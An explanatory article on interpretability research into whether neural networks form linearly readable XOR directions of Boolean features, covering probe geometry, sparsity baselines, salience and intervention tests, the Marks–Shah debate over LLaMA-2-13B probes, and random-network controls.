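# When small trained networks form explicit XOR directions: toy-model experiments on Boolean features

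## What an XOR direction is and how to test for one

An XOR direction is a direction in a neural network's internal state that represents the exclusive-or (XOR) of two properties of the input. If the properties are a and b, each either true (1) or false (0), their XOR is true when exactly one of them is true. A network that represents a and b may also represent their XOR separately, or it may not, in which case its later stages have to compute the XOR from a and b. Researchers use small networks with synthetic inputs to study which of these happens, because they can control how many properties exist, how often each one is true and what the network has to output.

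Interest in the question grew after simple detectors called linear probes recovered XORs of unrelated properties from the language model LLaMA-2-13B. *Compressed Computation* (2025) restates a practical worry behind that interest. If someone fits a detector for a on data where b is always false, a and the XOR of a and b have the same value in every example, so the detector may have learned either one. When b is true, the two have opposite values, and a detector that learned the XOR is wrong on every input.

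### Layers, activations and probes

A feedforward network passes its input through a series of layers. Each layer computes weighted sums of its inputs, adds a constant (the bias) to each sum and applies an activation function to the result. The textbook section *8.1 Feedforward Neural Networks* gives the rectified linear unit, ReLU(x) = max(0, x), as a common choice. It keeps positive numbers and turns negative ones into zero. The activation function has to be nonlinear, because stacked linear layers can do no more than a single linear layer. Each sum with its activation function is a neuron. The layers between the input and the output layer are hidden layers, and a hidden layer's width is its number of neurons. Training adjusts the weights and biases in small steps to reduce a loss, a number that measures how wrong the outputs are.

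For each input, a hidden layer of d neurons produces d numbers, called activations, which together form a point in a d-dimensional activation space. A direction in that space is a list of d weights. Reading along the direction means multiplying each activation by its weight and adding the results.

*Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition* (2024) defines a Boolean feature as a function that assigns 0 (false) or 1 (true) to every input. Basic features come with the input or are used directly by the network, while XORs and other combinations are derived from them. In the simplest picture, the activations are a sum, h = a·u + b·v + …, where u is the direction of a and v is the direction of b.

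To build a linear probe, a researcher records a layer's activations on many inputs for which a feature's value is known, fits one weight per neuron and a threshold to predict that value, and checks the predictions on new inputs. If they are accurate, the feature is called linearly readable at that layer. A feature can be linearly readable even if the rest of the network doesn't use it.

### The geometry and algebra of XOR

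With a on one axis and b on the other, the four possible combinations are the corners of a square. OR is true at every corner except (0,0), and the line a + b = 1/2 separates that corner from the rest. AND is true only at (1,1), which the line a + b = 3/2 separates from the rest. XOR is true at (1,0) and (0,1), which are diagonally opposite, and no straight line separates them from the other two corners.

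Khapra, in *Linearly Separable Boolean Functions*, uses four inequalities to prove that no linear rule can compute XOR. A linear rule outputs "true" when w₀ + w₁a + w₂b is at least zero. XOR is false at (0,0), so w₀ must be negative. It is true at (1,0) and (0,1), so w₁ and w₂ must each be at least −w₀. Their sum is then at least −2w₀, which is greater than −w₀ because −w₀ is positive. But XOR is false at (1,1), which requires w₁ + w₂ to be less than −w₀, so no choice of weights meets all four conditions.

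The same proof applies to linear probes. If a layer represents a and b along two directions and nothing else in the layer depends on them, any weighted sum of its activations reduces to w₀ + w₁a + w₂b, so no linear probe can read the XOR, however many neurons the layer has.

What is missing is a single ingredient. For 0/1 values,

XOR = a + b − 2ab,

and the product ab is simply AND. If some direction in the layer carries ab, a probe can add up a and b, subtract the product twice and obtain the XOR exactly. Geometrically, the new direction lifts the corner (1,1) out of the plane of the other three, and a flat surface can then pass between the true corners and the false ones. Other routes to XOR are the same identity rearranged. Hamblin, Saha and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Inhibition through Maximally Tense Images*, describe XOR as excitation from an OR feature with inhibition from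 an AND feature, and OR minus AND is again a + b − 2ab. *A PyTorch Library of Turing-Complete Neural Networks* (2026) gives one-neuron formulas for AND, ReLU(a + b − 1), and for NOR ("neither"), ReLU(1 − a − b). XOR is whatever remains when both are zero, so it equals 1 − AND − NOR.

No single neuron computes XOR, but two do:

XOR = ReLU(a − b) + ReLU(b − a).

The first neuron is active only on (1,0) and the second only on (0,1). The sum is the absolute value of a − b. *Introduction to Engineering Mathematics and Analysis* (2023) derives this solution and notes that two ReLUs are the minimum for a network with one hidden layer. (If a and b can also bypass the hidden layer and reach the output directly, one ReLU is enough, since a + b − 2·ReLU(a + b − 1) gives the same values.)

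Training doesn't necessarily find such a simple solution. *8.1 Feedforward Neural Networks* discusses a different Boolean function, "if x then y else z", which two neurons with weights of 1 and −1 can compute. After 10,000 passes through the data, gradient descent found a two-neuron network that was accurate to within 1%, but its weights were values like 2.47 and −2.74, and its neurons divided the problem differently. Inspecting weights is therefore an unreliable way to tell whether a network contains an XOR, even one this small.

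XOR is the smallest case of parity, which is the sum of several 0/1 features modulo 2. The parity of three features is a + b + c − 2(ab + ac + bc) + 4abc, which includes the three-way product abc as well as the pairwise products. A layer may therefore have no readable three-way parity even if every pairwise XOR is readable.

### How an XOR can appear without anyone asking for it

Any quantity that depends only on a and b can be written as c₀ + c₁a + c₂b + c₃ab. The coefficient c₃ measures how much the effect of a depends on b. If a neuron's c₃ is nonzero, its activation includes a multiple of ab, so a linear readout can recover the XOR from that neuron together with a and b.

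A layer can make XOR readable as a by-product of computing something else. For example, the neuron n = ReLU(a + b − 0.5) roughly counts how many of its two inputs are on. Its values at the four corners are 0, 0.5, 0.5 and 1.5, which gives c₃ = 0.5. Since 3a + 3b − 4n equals the XOR at every corner, XOR can be read exactly from a layer that carries a, b and n.

Reading a takes a weight of 1, while reading the XOR with that formula takes weights of 3, 3 and −4, so any noise in n grows fourfold. The smaller c₃ is, the larger the weights have to be. *Compressed Computation* reports the same pattern in a trained network, where XORs were linearly readable but required significantly larger readout weights than the basic features.

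### Dedicated, incidental, or left to later layers

A readable XOR can thus mean rather different things, and an unreadable one does not settle much either. Three situations need separate names.

A dedicated XOR direction is a direction that training produced to represent the XOR and that later computation uses. An incidental XOR can be read out linearly, but only as a by-product of other computation, as with the soft counter above. In a nonlinear readout, the layer has no XOR direction, and later layers compute the XOR from the basic features.

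A nonlinear readout can compute XOR from a single number even when a linear readout cannot. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, work through a layer that stores two features as h = a − b. A later layer recovers a as ReLU(h) and b as ReLU(−h). This fails only when both are true, because h is then 0, as it is when both are false. The XOR is false in both cases, so ReLU(h) + ReLU(−h) equals the XOR for all four inputs. Two ReLU neurons in the next layer can therefore compute the XOR exactly. But if a and b are independent and equally frequent, h has zero correlation with the XOR, so the best linear estimate is a constant. Shi and colleagues conclude more generally that a low linear-probe score need not mean that a feature is absent. *Probing artificial neural networks* (2021) makes the related point that most transformations between language-model layers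 are nonlinear, so a linear probe does not faithfully imitate what the next layer can extract.

If a network correctly outputs an XOR as a weighted sum of its last hidden layer's activations, that layer must contain an XOR direction, because the output weights point along one. Putting a threshold or a ReLU after the sum changes little, because the sum must still be higher when the XOR is true than when it is false. A successful probe of that layer therefore only confirms that training worked. Probes are more informative for XORs that the task never rewarded and for earlier hidden layers. In that last layer, it is more useful to measure how strong the XOR is compared with the basic features.

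### What probe accuracy hides

An OR detector needs only the directions for a and b, and it matches XOR except when both features are true. If the features are independent and each is true half the time, the detector scores 75% on XOR, so a probe must score above 75% to show that XOR is readable.

This baseline rises steeply when features are rarely true. If each feature is independently true with probability p, the OR detector is wrong with probability p², and a rule that always outputs "false" is wrong with probability 2p(1 − p).

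| Each feature is true | OR detector's accuracy on XOR | "Always false" | Inputs with both true, per 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% of the time | 75% | 50% | 2,500 |
| 20% | 96% | 68% | 400 |
| 5% | 99.75% | 90.5% | 25 |
| 1% | 99.99% | 98.02% | 1 |

When a and b are each active 5% of the time, a probe with 99.7% accuracy on XOR may not have found an XOR direction. Scores based on explained variance have the same problem, because a weighted sum of a and b alone explains about 89.5% of the variance of XOR at 5%, but none at 50%.

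The remedy is to report accuracy separately for inputs on which both features are true, where the OR detector scores 0% at every sparsity. Accuracy on the other inputs is needed too, because the "always false" rule scores 100% when both features are true but fails when exactly one is. Averaging accuracy over the four combinations of a and b with equal weight also works, since no linear rule in a and b alone can then exceed 75%, whatever the value of p. Sparse data requires deliberate sampling, because with only 25 inputs in 10,000 having both features true, a test set of ordinary size gives little information about accuracy on them.

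Correlated features can also make XOR readable without a separate XOR direction. If a and b never occur together, XOR and OR are the same function on the data. If a occurs only together with b, XOR equals b − a. In general, when one of the four combinations of a and b is missing, a line can separate the remaining three in any way, so a readable XOR is not evidence of anything beyond the basic features.

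### Salience and intervention

Once a probe has passed this test, the next measurement is salience, meaning how much the activations vary along a feature's direction. Salience affects whether a detector picks up the wrong feature. Suppose a change in a moves the activations by a distance α along one direction, and a change in the XOR moves them by β along a perpendicular one. A probe for a that is trained only on data where b is false will use both directions, in proportion to α and β, because both separate the examples. Its threshold will be midway, at (α² + β²)/2. When b is true, the probe's score is α² if a is true and β² if a is false, provided that b's own direction is perpendicular to the other two. The probe still classifies these inputs correctly if α is larger than β. If α and β are equal, they all land on the threshold, and if β is larger, they are all misclassified. A weak XOR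 direction therefore causes limited errors in probes for basic features, at least when noise is low.

Low salience suggests that an XOR direction is incidental but doesn't prove it, because a later layer can amplify a weak signal with large weights. An incidental direction can also happen to be strong.

Intervention is the more decisive test. A researcher changes the activations along the XOR direction and measures whether the outputs change. For example, the researcher might replace the component along that direction with its average (ablation) or with its value from an input where the XOR is different. Changes of the same size in random directions serve as a control. The outputs that depend on the XOR should change if the direction is dedicated and stay roughly the same if it is incidental.

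| | Linear probe, both-true inputs checked | Salience | Changing the XOR component |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dedicated XOR direction | succeeds | often substantial | changes outputs that depend on the XOR |
| Incidental XOR | succeeds, often with large weights | usually low | has little effect |
| Nonlinear readout | fails at this layer | no XOR direction to measure | not applicable; changing a or b alters the output |

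The rows can overlap. A layer may hold an incidental XOR while later layers compute the XOR again from a and b, and only an intervention will reveal this. In sparse data, the XOR correlates strongly with both a and b, so a probe's XOR direction overlaps considerably with the directions of a and b. Removing the whole XOR direction would therefore damage those features too, so a fair test removes only the part perpendicular to the directions of a and b.

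Studies of larger networks suggest that what a probe can read from a network's activations can differ from what the network uses. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) examines a probe that separates true from false statements in the language model Gemma-2-9B-Instruct. The study broke the probe's direction down into features from a sparse autoencoder, an auxiliary network that expresses activations as combinations of many learned directions, few of them active at once, and ranked those features by their weight in the probe and by their effect on the model's behaviour. The two rankings overlapped by only about 12%. Ablating features that ranked high on both flipped up to 27% of the model's outputs, compared with 6% for features that mattered only to the probe and 1% for random features. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) studied networks that count objects in images. In the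 final layers, probes could read the count accurately from the activations for image regions showing the objects, but those activations had no causal influence on the output. The corresponding activations in the middle layers did influence the output, although probes read the count from them poorly. Neither study concerns XOR or toy networks, but both give reason not to infer from a probe's score alone that a network uses the information the probe reads.

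### What the experiments vary

Sparsity is how rarely features are true. Some experiments fix the probability p that a feature is true, and others fix or bound the number s that are true at once. Sparsity inflates the OR baseline and also weakens the training pressure to get XOR right, because at p = 5%, a network that outputs OR instead of XOR is wrong on only one input in 400. Correlation changes how often each corner occurs, which affects both how hard the task is and what a probe score means.

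Layer width matters because the number of pairs grows quickly with the number of features. A hundred features form 4,950 pairs, and the two-neuron circuit for each would take 9,900 neurons. A narrower layer has to share neurons among pairs or leave some XORs out. This sharing is a form of superposition, which means representing or computing more features than there are dimensions or neurons. *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) distinguishes storing features this way from the stronger possibility of computing in superposition. Superposition causes interference, in which other active features disturb the readout of a given feature. If the features have directions of length 1, reading along the direction of feature i returns fᵢ plus, for every other active feature, the overlap (inner product) between its direction and that of i. With at most s active features and no overlap larger than μ, the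 disturbance is at most sμ, so features can be packed more closely when few are active at once.

The task determines whether computing XOR lowers the loss, or some other function of the same pair does, or no function of the pair does. The activation function determines how easily the product ab arises. A purely linear layer never produces it. A ReLU neuron's output includes an ab term whenever its threshold makes the effect of a depend on b, and a single neuron that squares its input can compute XOR, since (a − b)² = a + b − 2ab for 0/1 values.

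## The language-model probes that raised the question

The claim that networks represent XORs without an evident need for them came out of a disagreement about contrast-consistent search (CCS), a method that looks for a language model's representation of truth without using labels. CCS takes pairs of texts that differ only in the answer, such as "true" or "false", and subtracts from each text's activations the average for texts with the same answer. It then searches for a direction along which the two texts in every pair have opposite values. When researchers at Google DeepMind added an irrelevant word to the texts, either "banana" or "shed", CCS found a direction that sorted the texts by that word.

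Rohin Shah, one of those researchers, explained this with an XOR. Within a pair, has_banana stays the same and has_true flips, so has_banana XOR has_true also flips and meets the search's requirement. Subtracting the averages removes has_true but leaves the XOR. The explanation only works if the model represents the XOR along a separate direction. Shah thought it did, because a model with separate directions for a, b and their XOR can read any Boolean function of a and b linearly. He guessed that the pattern would recur elsewhere, though he didn't claim it for arbitrary features.

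Sam Marks, an interpretability researcher, found even this hard to believe. In January 2024 he ran an experiment to refute it, but the result supported Shah's view.

### Alice, Bob and the word "not"

Marks started with 1,500 statements about the locations of cities, some true and some false, and 1,500 negated statements. He put "Alice:" in front of half of the statements and their negations, and "Bob:" in front of the rest. Each text then had three Boolean features: has_alice, has_not and label, which is true if the statement is true. For example, "Alice: The city of Turin is not in Italy" has the first two features but not the third.

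He ran the texts through LLaMA-2-13B and recorded the layer 14 activations on the final token, which was always the full stop. This gave him a 5,120-dimensional vector for each text. He trained linear probes on 80% of the texts and tested them on the other 20%, about 600 texts. Only the test result counts, because a linear probe with 5,120 weights can fit almost any labelling of 2,400 training examples.

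The probe for has_alice XOR has_not was nearly perfect on the test texts, far above the OR baseline, which is 75% because each feature is true for half of the texts. Memorising cities would not have helped, since a statement and its negation have the same speaker and therefore opposite values of the XOR. Marks chose this pair because he could think of no reason for a language model to compute its XOR. The XOR of has_not and label was readable too, but it has a natural meaning because it is true when the text names the city's actual country, whether or not the text contains "not".

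Marks then centred the negated and unnegated texts separately by subtracting each group's average activations, so a linear probe could no longer detect has_not. This makes the test stricter because, without b, an OR detector is no longer available, and a rule based on a alone scores 50% on the XOR instead of 75%. The probes for both XORs involving has_not still worked.

He also looked at the principal components of the activations, which are perpendicular directions ordered by how much the activations vary along them. The feature `has_not` appeared along the first component and `has_alice` along the third, while their XOR became visible only from the sixth onwards. The XOR was therefore less salient than the basic features, although the ordering alone doesn't show by how much.

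The result held in two variants. In one, Marks moved the names to the end of the text and read the activations there. In the other, he added "true" or "false" and then "banana" or "shed" to text that a LLaMA model had generated at random. In every case he examined, the XOR probes were perfect or nearly perfect.

These probes were linear, which matters because success with a quadratic probe would have given Marks no evidence of an XOR direction. In *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes*, Lee and Kondor (2026) study families of probes that keep the same power when the activations are rewritten in different coordinates by an invertible linear map and a shift. They prove that the only finite-dimensional families with this property are the polynomials up to a fixed degree. Linear probes are degree 1 and quadratic probes are the next family up. Because the product ab has degree 2, a quadratic probe can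 compute the XOR from any layer that carries a and b linearly.

He found a linearly readable XOR of low salience. He didn't change the activations along the XOR direction to see whether the model's output depended on it, and he said that by "linearly represents" he meant only that an accurate linear probe exists. The XOR would meet that definition whether it was dedicated or incidental.

Two attempts on other models gave weaker results. One researcher used a language model internal to his organisation and 100,000 Amazon reviews, again with "Alice" or "Bob" in front. Probes for the speaker and for the review's sentiment each exceeded 90%, but the XOR probe reached at most 75%, depending on the layer. He reported this with low confidence. The best XOR score may still beat the OR baseline, which drops to about 70% if the speaker is always readable and the sentiment is readable 90% of the time.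 Another group tried Pythia-70m, a much smaller model with public snapshots from its training, and exceeded 75% only in the last layer, at training step 16,000. Whether a probe can read the XOR of arbitrary features may therefore depend on the size of the model or on which features one picks.

### Why readable XORs should break probes

Marks gave the name "representation of arbitrary XORs" to the claim that whenever a language model linearly represents features a and b, it also linearly represents their XOR. He thought this would be very surprising if true.

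A probe trained to detect feature a using only data where feature b is false also picks up a XOR b. If a and a XOR b are equally salient, the probe's accuracy falls to 50% once b becomes true. Almost any change of data, such as the switch from film reviews to product reviews, alters some feature that was constant in training. Equal salience would therefore make probes fail after nearly every such change, but in practice they often generalise reasonably well. In Marks's own data, a probe for label trained only on "Alice:" texts worked well on "Bob:" texts. Transfer from unnegated to negated statements was much worse.

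The other reason is the number of features. If the claim also applies to XORs of XORs, a model with three features a, b and c has to represent a XOR b XOR c as well as the three pairs, and N features give nearly 2ᴺ combinations. One respondent showed that a space needs at least about 2^(N/2) dimensions for linear probes to read every multi-way XOR of N freely varying features. The proof uses a theorem of Forster's on how many dimensions a table of signs requires. LLaMA-2-13B has 5,120 dimensions, so the strongest form of the claim is false for any model of that width with more than 24 such features. For pairs alone, the theorem requires only about 0.7N dimensions, so it does not rule out a model representing every pairwise XOR.

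### Shah's reply, in algebra

Shah responded to the generalisation argument by proposing that basic features are more salient than their XORs. He argued that if the activations vary twice as much with a as with a XOR b, a should outweigh the XOR even after b changes, and the probe should still classify every input correctly, though with somewhat less confidence.

The algebra supports him. Write the activations as

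h = a·u + b·v + (a XOR b)·x,

where u, v and x are the directions of a, b and the XOR, and u and x have lengths α and β. Switching a on moves the activations by u + x while b is false, which is the direction the probe learns, and by u − x once b is true. The probe's score then changes by

(u + x)·(u − x) = α² − β².

The probe works if α is larger than β and reverses if β is larger, even if u and x are not perpendicular, because the cross terms cancel. A change in b can also shift all scores equally, by the overlap between v and the probe's direction, and this can push inputs over the threshold even without any XOR.

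For half the salience, set α = 1 and β = 0.5, with u and x perpendicular. In training the scores are 0 and 1.25, and the threshold is 0.625. When b is true and its direction does not overlap with the probe's, the scores are 0.25 for a false and 1 for a true. Both are on the right side, at a distance of 0.375 from the threshold instead of 0.625, which is 60% of the original margin. (If "half" refers to variance instead of distance, β² is 0.5 and a third of the margin remains.)

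The effect of the smaller margin on the error rate depends on the noise. If the noise is Gaussian and equally large in every direction, with a standard deviation of 0.25, the probe's error rate rises from 1.3% on the training distribution to 9% when b is true, while a probe along u alone would have an error rate of 2.3% on both. At that noise level, though, a probe could classify the XOR correctly only 84% of the time. For a probe to reach 99% accuracy on the XOR, as in Marks's experiment, the noise has to be less than half as large, and the error rate of the probe for a then stays below 0.1% when b is true. So the same representation can support both nearly perfect XOR probes and probes that generalise well, provided that the XOR is clearly less salient. When noise is low, the difference in salience doesn't need to be big to explain the generalisation, though one respondent doubted that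 the difference visible in Marks's principal components was big enough.

Shah also suggested that a probe might ignore the weaker direction altogether, though he thought this unlikely. In this simple model, the probe always uses both directions. *Compressed Computation* points out that regularisation, which penalises large probe weights, favours the feature *a* over an XOR that needs larger weights to read.

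Negated statements allow a check on a real model, because the XOR of truth and negation is sometimes stronger there than truth itself. *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction* (2026) defines t_A as the average difference between true and false affirmative statements, and t_N as the same difference for negated ones. If u is the direction of truth and x is the direction of truth XOR negation, then t_A is u + x and t_N is u − x, so their sum is 2u and their difference is 2x. The paper calls u the general direction and x the polarity direction. *Truth is Universal* (2024) used the same two directions to describe truth in language models as a two-dimensional subspace.

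In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) trained probes on Marks's unnegated city statements at every layer of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and applied them to the negated ones. They measured how often a true statement scores higher than a false one, which a shift common to all the scores does not affect. From layer 4 to layer 10 the rate was close to 0%, an almost complete reversal, although the same probes were nearly perfect on unnegated statements. At layer 7, the polarity direction explained about 0.38 of the truth-related variance and the general direction about 0.1, so the algebra predicts the reversal. At layer 12, which *Truth is Universal* had studied, each explained about 0.33. In the middle layers the general direction explained more than the polarity direction, and the probes generalised well.

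This supports Shah's account of when probes fail, but it is weak evidence for arbitrary XORs. In the early layers, the model may just represent whether the city and the country belong together. That match would then be the basic feature, and later layers would compute truth as the XOR of the match and the presence of the word "not". Poulis and colleagues conclude that the early layers have not yet computed truth.

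### Rival explanations

The algebra shows what follows if XORs are readable and weak, but it doesn't explain why a model would have them or why they would be weak. Marks, Shah and others proposed several explanations, most of which apply to small networks as well as large ones.

In the incidental explanation, the XOR is a by-product. The simplest version is that a deep stack of nonlinear layers produces an XOR direction by chance. Marks rejected this version because the XOR was no longer readable after he shuffled the model's weights, but Fabien Roger found that random networks do produce readable XORs if their inputs are redundant enough. Marks favored a version in which the XOR comes from useful computation. Suppose a means "the first name is Michael" and b means "the last name is Jordan". A model has good reason to compute their AND, and a probe can then subtract twice the AND from a +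 b to get the XOR. Has_alice and has_not have no such natural conjunction, but many useful features might each correlate slightly with their XOR, and a probe could add them up.

Marks found this somewhat surprising too, because nearly perfect accuracy requires either many such features or very little noise. By a rough calculation, 99% accuracy takes about 90 of these features if a and b are free of noise and each feature carries the AND with independent noise as large as its signal, or about 9,000 if the noise is ten times the signal. *Compressed Computation* later proposed a more efficient source, in which circuits for one Boolean operation also make the others readable.

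Shah added what he called a decay postulate, under which an incidental XOR is weaker the more basic features it combines. This would explain why basic features are more salient than XORs. It would also limit the readable XORs to roughly the N²/2 pairs, since combinations of three or more features would be too faint to read.

The utility explanation is that training produces XORs because later layers benefit from them. Basic features lower the loss more, so training gives them more resources, such as larger weights. Marks objected that XORs like has_true XOR has_banana are useless. He said the explanation would work only if the model learned to compute XORs in bulk and never used most of them. Shah replied that XORs with has_not may be an exception, because "not" reverses the meaning of much of what surrounds it. A model might therefore combine has_not with every other feature, but this would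 not produce XORs of three or more features. Marks found this sensible for has_not but not for the banana example. Shah expected both explanations to be partly true, with the strong XORs arising because they are useful and the rest as by-products.

The writer Gwern suggested that computing many XORs may be useful because early layers process a text before the model has identified the task. Later layers can then use whichever combinations are relevant. He predicted that unused XORs would disappear at very low loss, or under training methods that reward sparse activity, and that deleting them would make it harder for the model to learn new tasks. Another respondent expected a general-purpose representation to take several layers to build, and so predicted that XOR probes would perform worse in layers before the fourteenth.

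Hoagy, a pseudonymous respondent, proposed that the model computes feature a slightly differently when feature b is present, because the two computations share components, and that it doesn't compute the XOR separately. A shared component could be an attention head, which copies information from earlier tokens to later ones and divides a fixed total of attention among the tokens it reads. A head that fetches both a and b has less attention left for a when b is also present. Similarly, a neuron that responds to both may already be close to its maximum when the second one arrives. Shah counted this as a kind of incidental explanation, but its predictions are more specific.

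Hoagy's idea closely fits the algebra. The movement for a is u + x when b is false and u − x when b is true, so x is half the difference between them. If the two movements have the same length and differ in direction by 20 degrees, the XOR's salience is about 18% of a's, and a probe for a trained with b false keeps 94% of its margin when b is true. A modest but systematic difference is therefore enough to make the XOR readable at low noise, and it barely harms probes for a.

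Ryan Greenblatt linked the effect to how salient the features are. He predicted that models combine their most salient features with many others and their less salient ones with few. On this view, Marks's features would all be among the most salient in his data, since his texts were short and varied in little else. Marks doubted that truth was among the 50 most salient features on such texts, but said he would agree if the number were somewhat larger.

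The last proposal is that the model keeps a tag recording which features are basic, writes XORs weakly, and strengthens any XOR that it starts to treat as basic. A tag would also explain why a model that computes many XORs doesn't go on to combine them with each other. Marks considered the idea too neat to be likely, but noted that finding the tag would be useful because it could be used to list a model's basic features. Shah thought a tag was unnecessary because larger weights for more useful features would have the same effect. Marks answered that a difference in weights would itself be a way of tracking which features are basic, and worth looking for.

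In small networks with synthetic features, these explanations predict different things:

| Explanation | XORs that no output needs | What should change them |
|---|---|---|
| Incidental by-product | readable but weak | more computation that depends on a and b jointly makes them clearer; three-way XORs are much fainter |
| Utility | absent, unless the network computes XORs in bulk | rewarding an XOR strengthens it; penalising unused activity removes it |
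| Interference | readable but weak | more features per neuron strengthens them; separate neurons for each feature remove them |
| Salience of the inputs | readable mainly for the strongest features | making a and b stronger makes their XOR easier to read |
| Tagging | present at low strength | an XOR gains strength when the network starts to use it as a basic feature, beyond what the weights that compute it explain |

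### A test on small networks

Hoagy suggested testing his explanation by training a small network on an artificial task with a known set of features and no reason to learn their XORs, then probing for the XORs anyway. Adding features should force more of them to share neurons, so if interference produces the XORs, they should become easier to read. When someone asked whether the effect should appear in Pythia-70m, Hoagy expected accuracy above 50%. But an OR detector would already score 75%, or more if the features are sparse, so that is the relevant bar.

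If a trained network did form XORs, training might have produced them for some reason that the experimenter had missed. Hoagy therefore also suggested setting the weights by hand, so that the network computes many features in superposition but is not designed to compute any XOR. Any XOR that a probe then finds must be a by-product.

He was less confident in another idea, disabling the neurons or attention heads that matter most for computing a and checking whether the XOR is still readable. The XOR could disappear because the intervention destroyed a dedicated direction that depends on a, or survive because enough of a remained to produce it.

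## XOR in networks that were never trained

A probe that reads XOR from a trained network is evidence about training only if the same probe fails on an untrained one. Random networks also have nonlinear neurons, and each neuron combines its inputs in a way that could make its output depend partly on their products. Marks and Fabien Roger each tested this after the LLaMA probes had succeeded, and their results support different conclusions.

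### LLaMA with shuffled weights

Marks shuffled the entries of each weight array in LLaMA-2-13B along the array's last dimension. This erases what the model learned but keeps basic statistics, such as the size of the weights, that fresh random weights might not match. He then repeated the Alice and Bob experiment.

Probes could still recover has_alice and has_not, which is unsurprising because even a scrambled network gives "Alice" the same starting vector every time the word appears. They could not recover label, which counts of individual words don't predict. The probe for has_alice XOR has_not did not exceed the 75% accuracy that an OR detector would reach. He therefore rejected the idea that the XOR arises by chance.

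Some of his accuracies for the shuffled network were below 50%, which started a dispute. Roger found them suspicious, and another respondent pointed out that a reasonable probe given pure noise should predict the more common answer.

The cause was how Marks split the data. His statements were balanced, so no place name predicted truth over the whole set. Suppose ten statements mention India and five of them are true. If the training set gets all five true ones and three of the false ones, only two false ones remain for the test. A probe that learns to associate India with truth then gets both wrong. This can happen because the training and test sets are not independent, even though they come from the same distribution.

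The negated statements probably made this worse, although Marks did not test that. A statement and its negation share a city, a country and a speaker, but have opposite values of label and of has_alice XOR has_not. With a random 80/20 split, about four in five test texts have their partner in the training set, so a probe that memorises words tends to predict the partner's value, which is wrong for the test text.

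This flaw lowers probe scores, so it doesn't cast doubt on the near-perfect XOR probes in the trained model. But it somewhat weakens the control, because overfitting might have hidden a faint XOR direction in the shuffled network.

One respondent suggested sampling both sets with replacement. Marks instead ran the probes again on 10,000 new inputs, for both the original and the shuffled model. These inputs had the same form as his earlier "banana" and "shed" texts, with either the most likely next token or the 100th most likely inserted before "true" or "false". He mainly wanted to check that the scores far below 50% would go away with more data.

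The rerun adds little evidence about XORs. The probes did badly on has_true. Marks attributed this to where they read: they used the last token, but "true" or "false" was the token before it. If a layer barely represents the feature a, there is no reason to expect it to represent a XOR b. Marks thought a proper test would need features that are clearly readable and do not depend on a single word.

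### Roger's random networks

Roger used a much simpler setting. Every input was a list of d features, each +1 or −1. He passed these inputs through ten randomly initialised ReLU blocks with skip connections, which add each block's input to its output so that the original features are not lost. He trained only the probes.

The probes could read XORs when the input consisted of many copies of a shorter list of features, but not when each feature appeared only once. So an untrained network can make XORs readable, at least if its inputs are redundant enough. Roger thought that features in transformers are often redundant, though perhaps not as redundant as his result requires.

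### Why one pair leaves such a faint trace

If true is +1 and false is −1, the XOR of x and y is (1 − xy)/2, because the product xy is −1 exactly when x and y differ. A probe for XOR must therefore recover xy. If x and y are independent and each is true half the time, xy is uncorrelated with both, so x and y do not help to estimate it linearly.

Take a neuron ReLU(z), where z = w₁x₁ + … + w_d·x_d and the weights are random with a typical size of 1/√d. This gives z a typical size of 1. Now single out two inputs, t = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, and treat the other d − 2 as Gaussian noise. Averaging over the noise turns the sharp bend of the ReLU into a smooth curve. For small t,

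average output ≈ 0.40 + 0.50t + 0.20t².

The linear term gives x₁ a coefficient of 0.50w₁. The product comes from the square. Since x₁² and x₂² are always 1,

t² = w₁² + w₂² + 2w₁w₂x₁x₂,

and the coefficient of x₁x₂ is 0.40w₁w₂. With weights of size 1/√d, a single feature has a coefficient of about 0.5/√d and a pair has one of about 0.4/d. The pair term is weaker by a factor of about 1.25√d, which is 12.5 for 100 inputs and 125 for 10,000.

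In *Generalization on the Unseen, Logic Reasoning and Degree Curriculum*, Abbe, Bengio and colleagues (2023) give the same rates for random ReLU neurons. The average squared coefficient is of order 1/d for one feature and 1/d² for a pair. They also prove that the readout weights must compensate for this, with an overall size that grows at least in proportion to d for the output to contain a pair product at a fixed strength, compared with √d for a single feature.

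These rates give some support to Shah's decay postulate, that incidental XORs get fainter as they combine more features. But the decay isn't perfectly regular, because the smoothed ReLU has no cubic term at zero, which makes three-way products fainter than the general pattern suggests. Abbe and colleagues trained a readout on random ReLU neurons using data in which a three-way product and a four-way product always had the same value. The readout gave the two equal weight, whereas a readout on random neurons with a polynomial activation function favoured the three-way product.

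Every neuron contains all the pair products, so a probe can't isolate one just by using large weights to amplify its faint term. About 73% of a random ReLU neuron's variance comes from single features and about 23% from pair products. With 100 inputs, 4,950 pairs share that 23%, so each pair accounts for about 0.005% of the neuron's variance, while each single feature accounts for about 0.7%. To isolate one product, a probe has to combine neurons so that the other 4,949 cancel.

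### How many pairs a layer can hold

The number of neurons limits how much cancelling is possible. The following count is derived here from standard linear algebra, not taken from a published result.

A set of k independent, balanced features has k(k − 1)/2 pair products, each with mean 0 and variance 1. Any two different products are uncorrelated, because multiplying them leaves at least two features that appear only once, and each of those averages to zero. Geometrically, the products are perpendicular vectors of length 1.

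A linear probe on N neurons can only produce weighted sums of N activations and a constant, and apart from the constant these sums fill at most N dimensions. The best R² for a product, meaning the share of its variance that a linear readout explains, is the squared length of that product's projection onto this N-dimensional space. For perpendicular vectors of length 1, the squared projections add up to at most N. So

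total R² over all pairs ≤ N, and mean R² ≤ N / (k(k − 1)/2).

With 100 features and 1,000 neurons, the mean R² is at most 1,000/4,950, or about 0.20. If the layer also carries the 100 single features perfectly, they take up 100 of the dimensions and the limit falls to about 0.18. The XOR is the product rescaled and shifted, so its R² is the same.

The limit also applies to trained networks, but it constrains only the average across pairs. A trained network could have a perfect direction for each of 1,000 pairs and no direction at all for the other 3,950. A random network has no bias toward particular pairs, so each pair gets roughly the average. Adding layers doesn't raise the limit, because the formula counts only the neurons that the probe reads.

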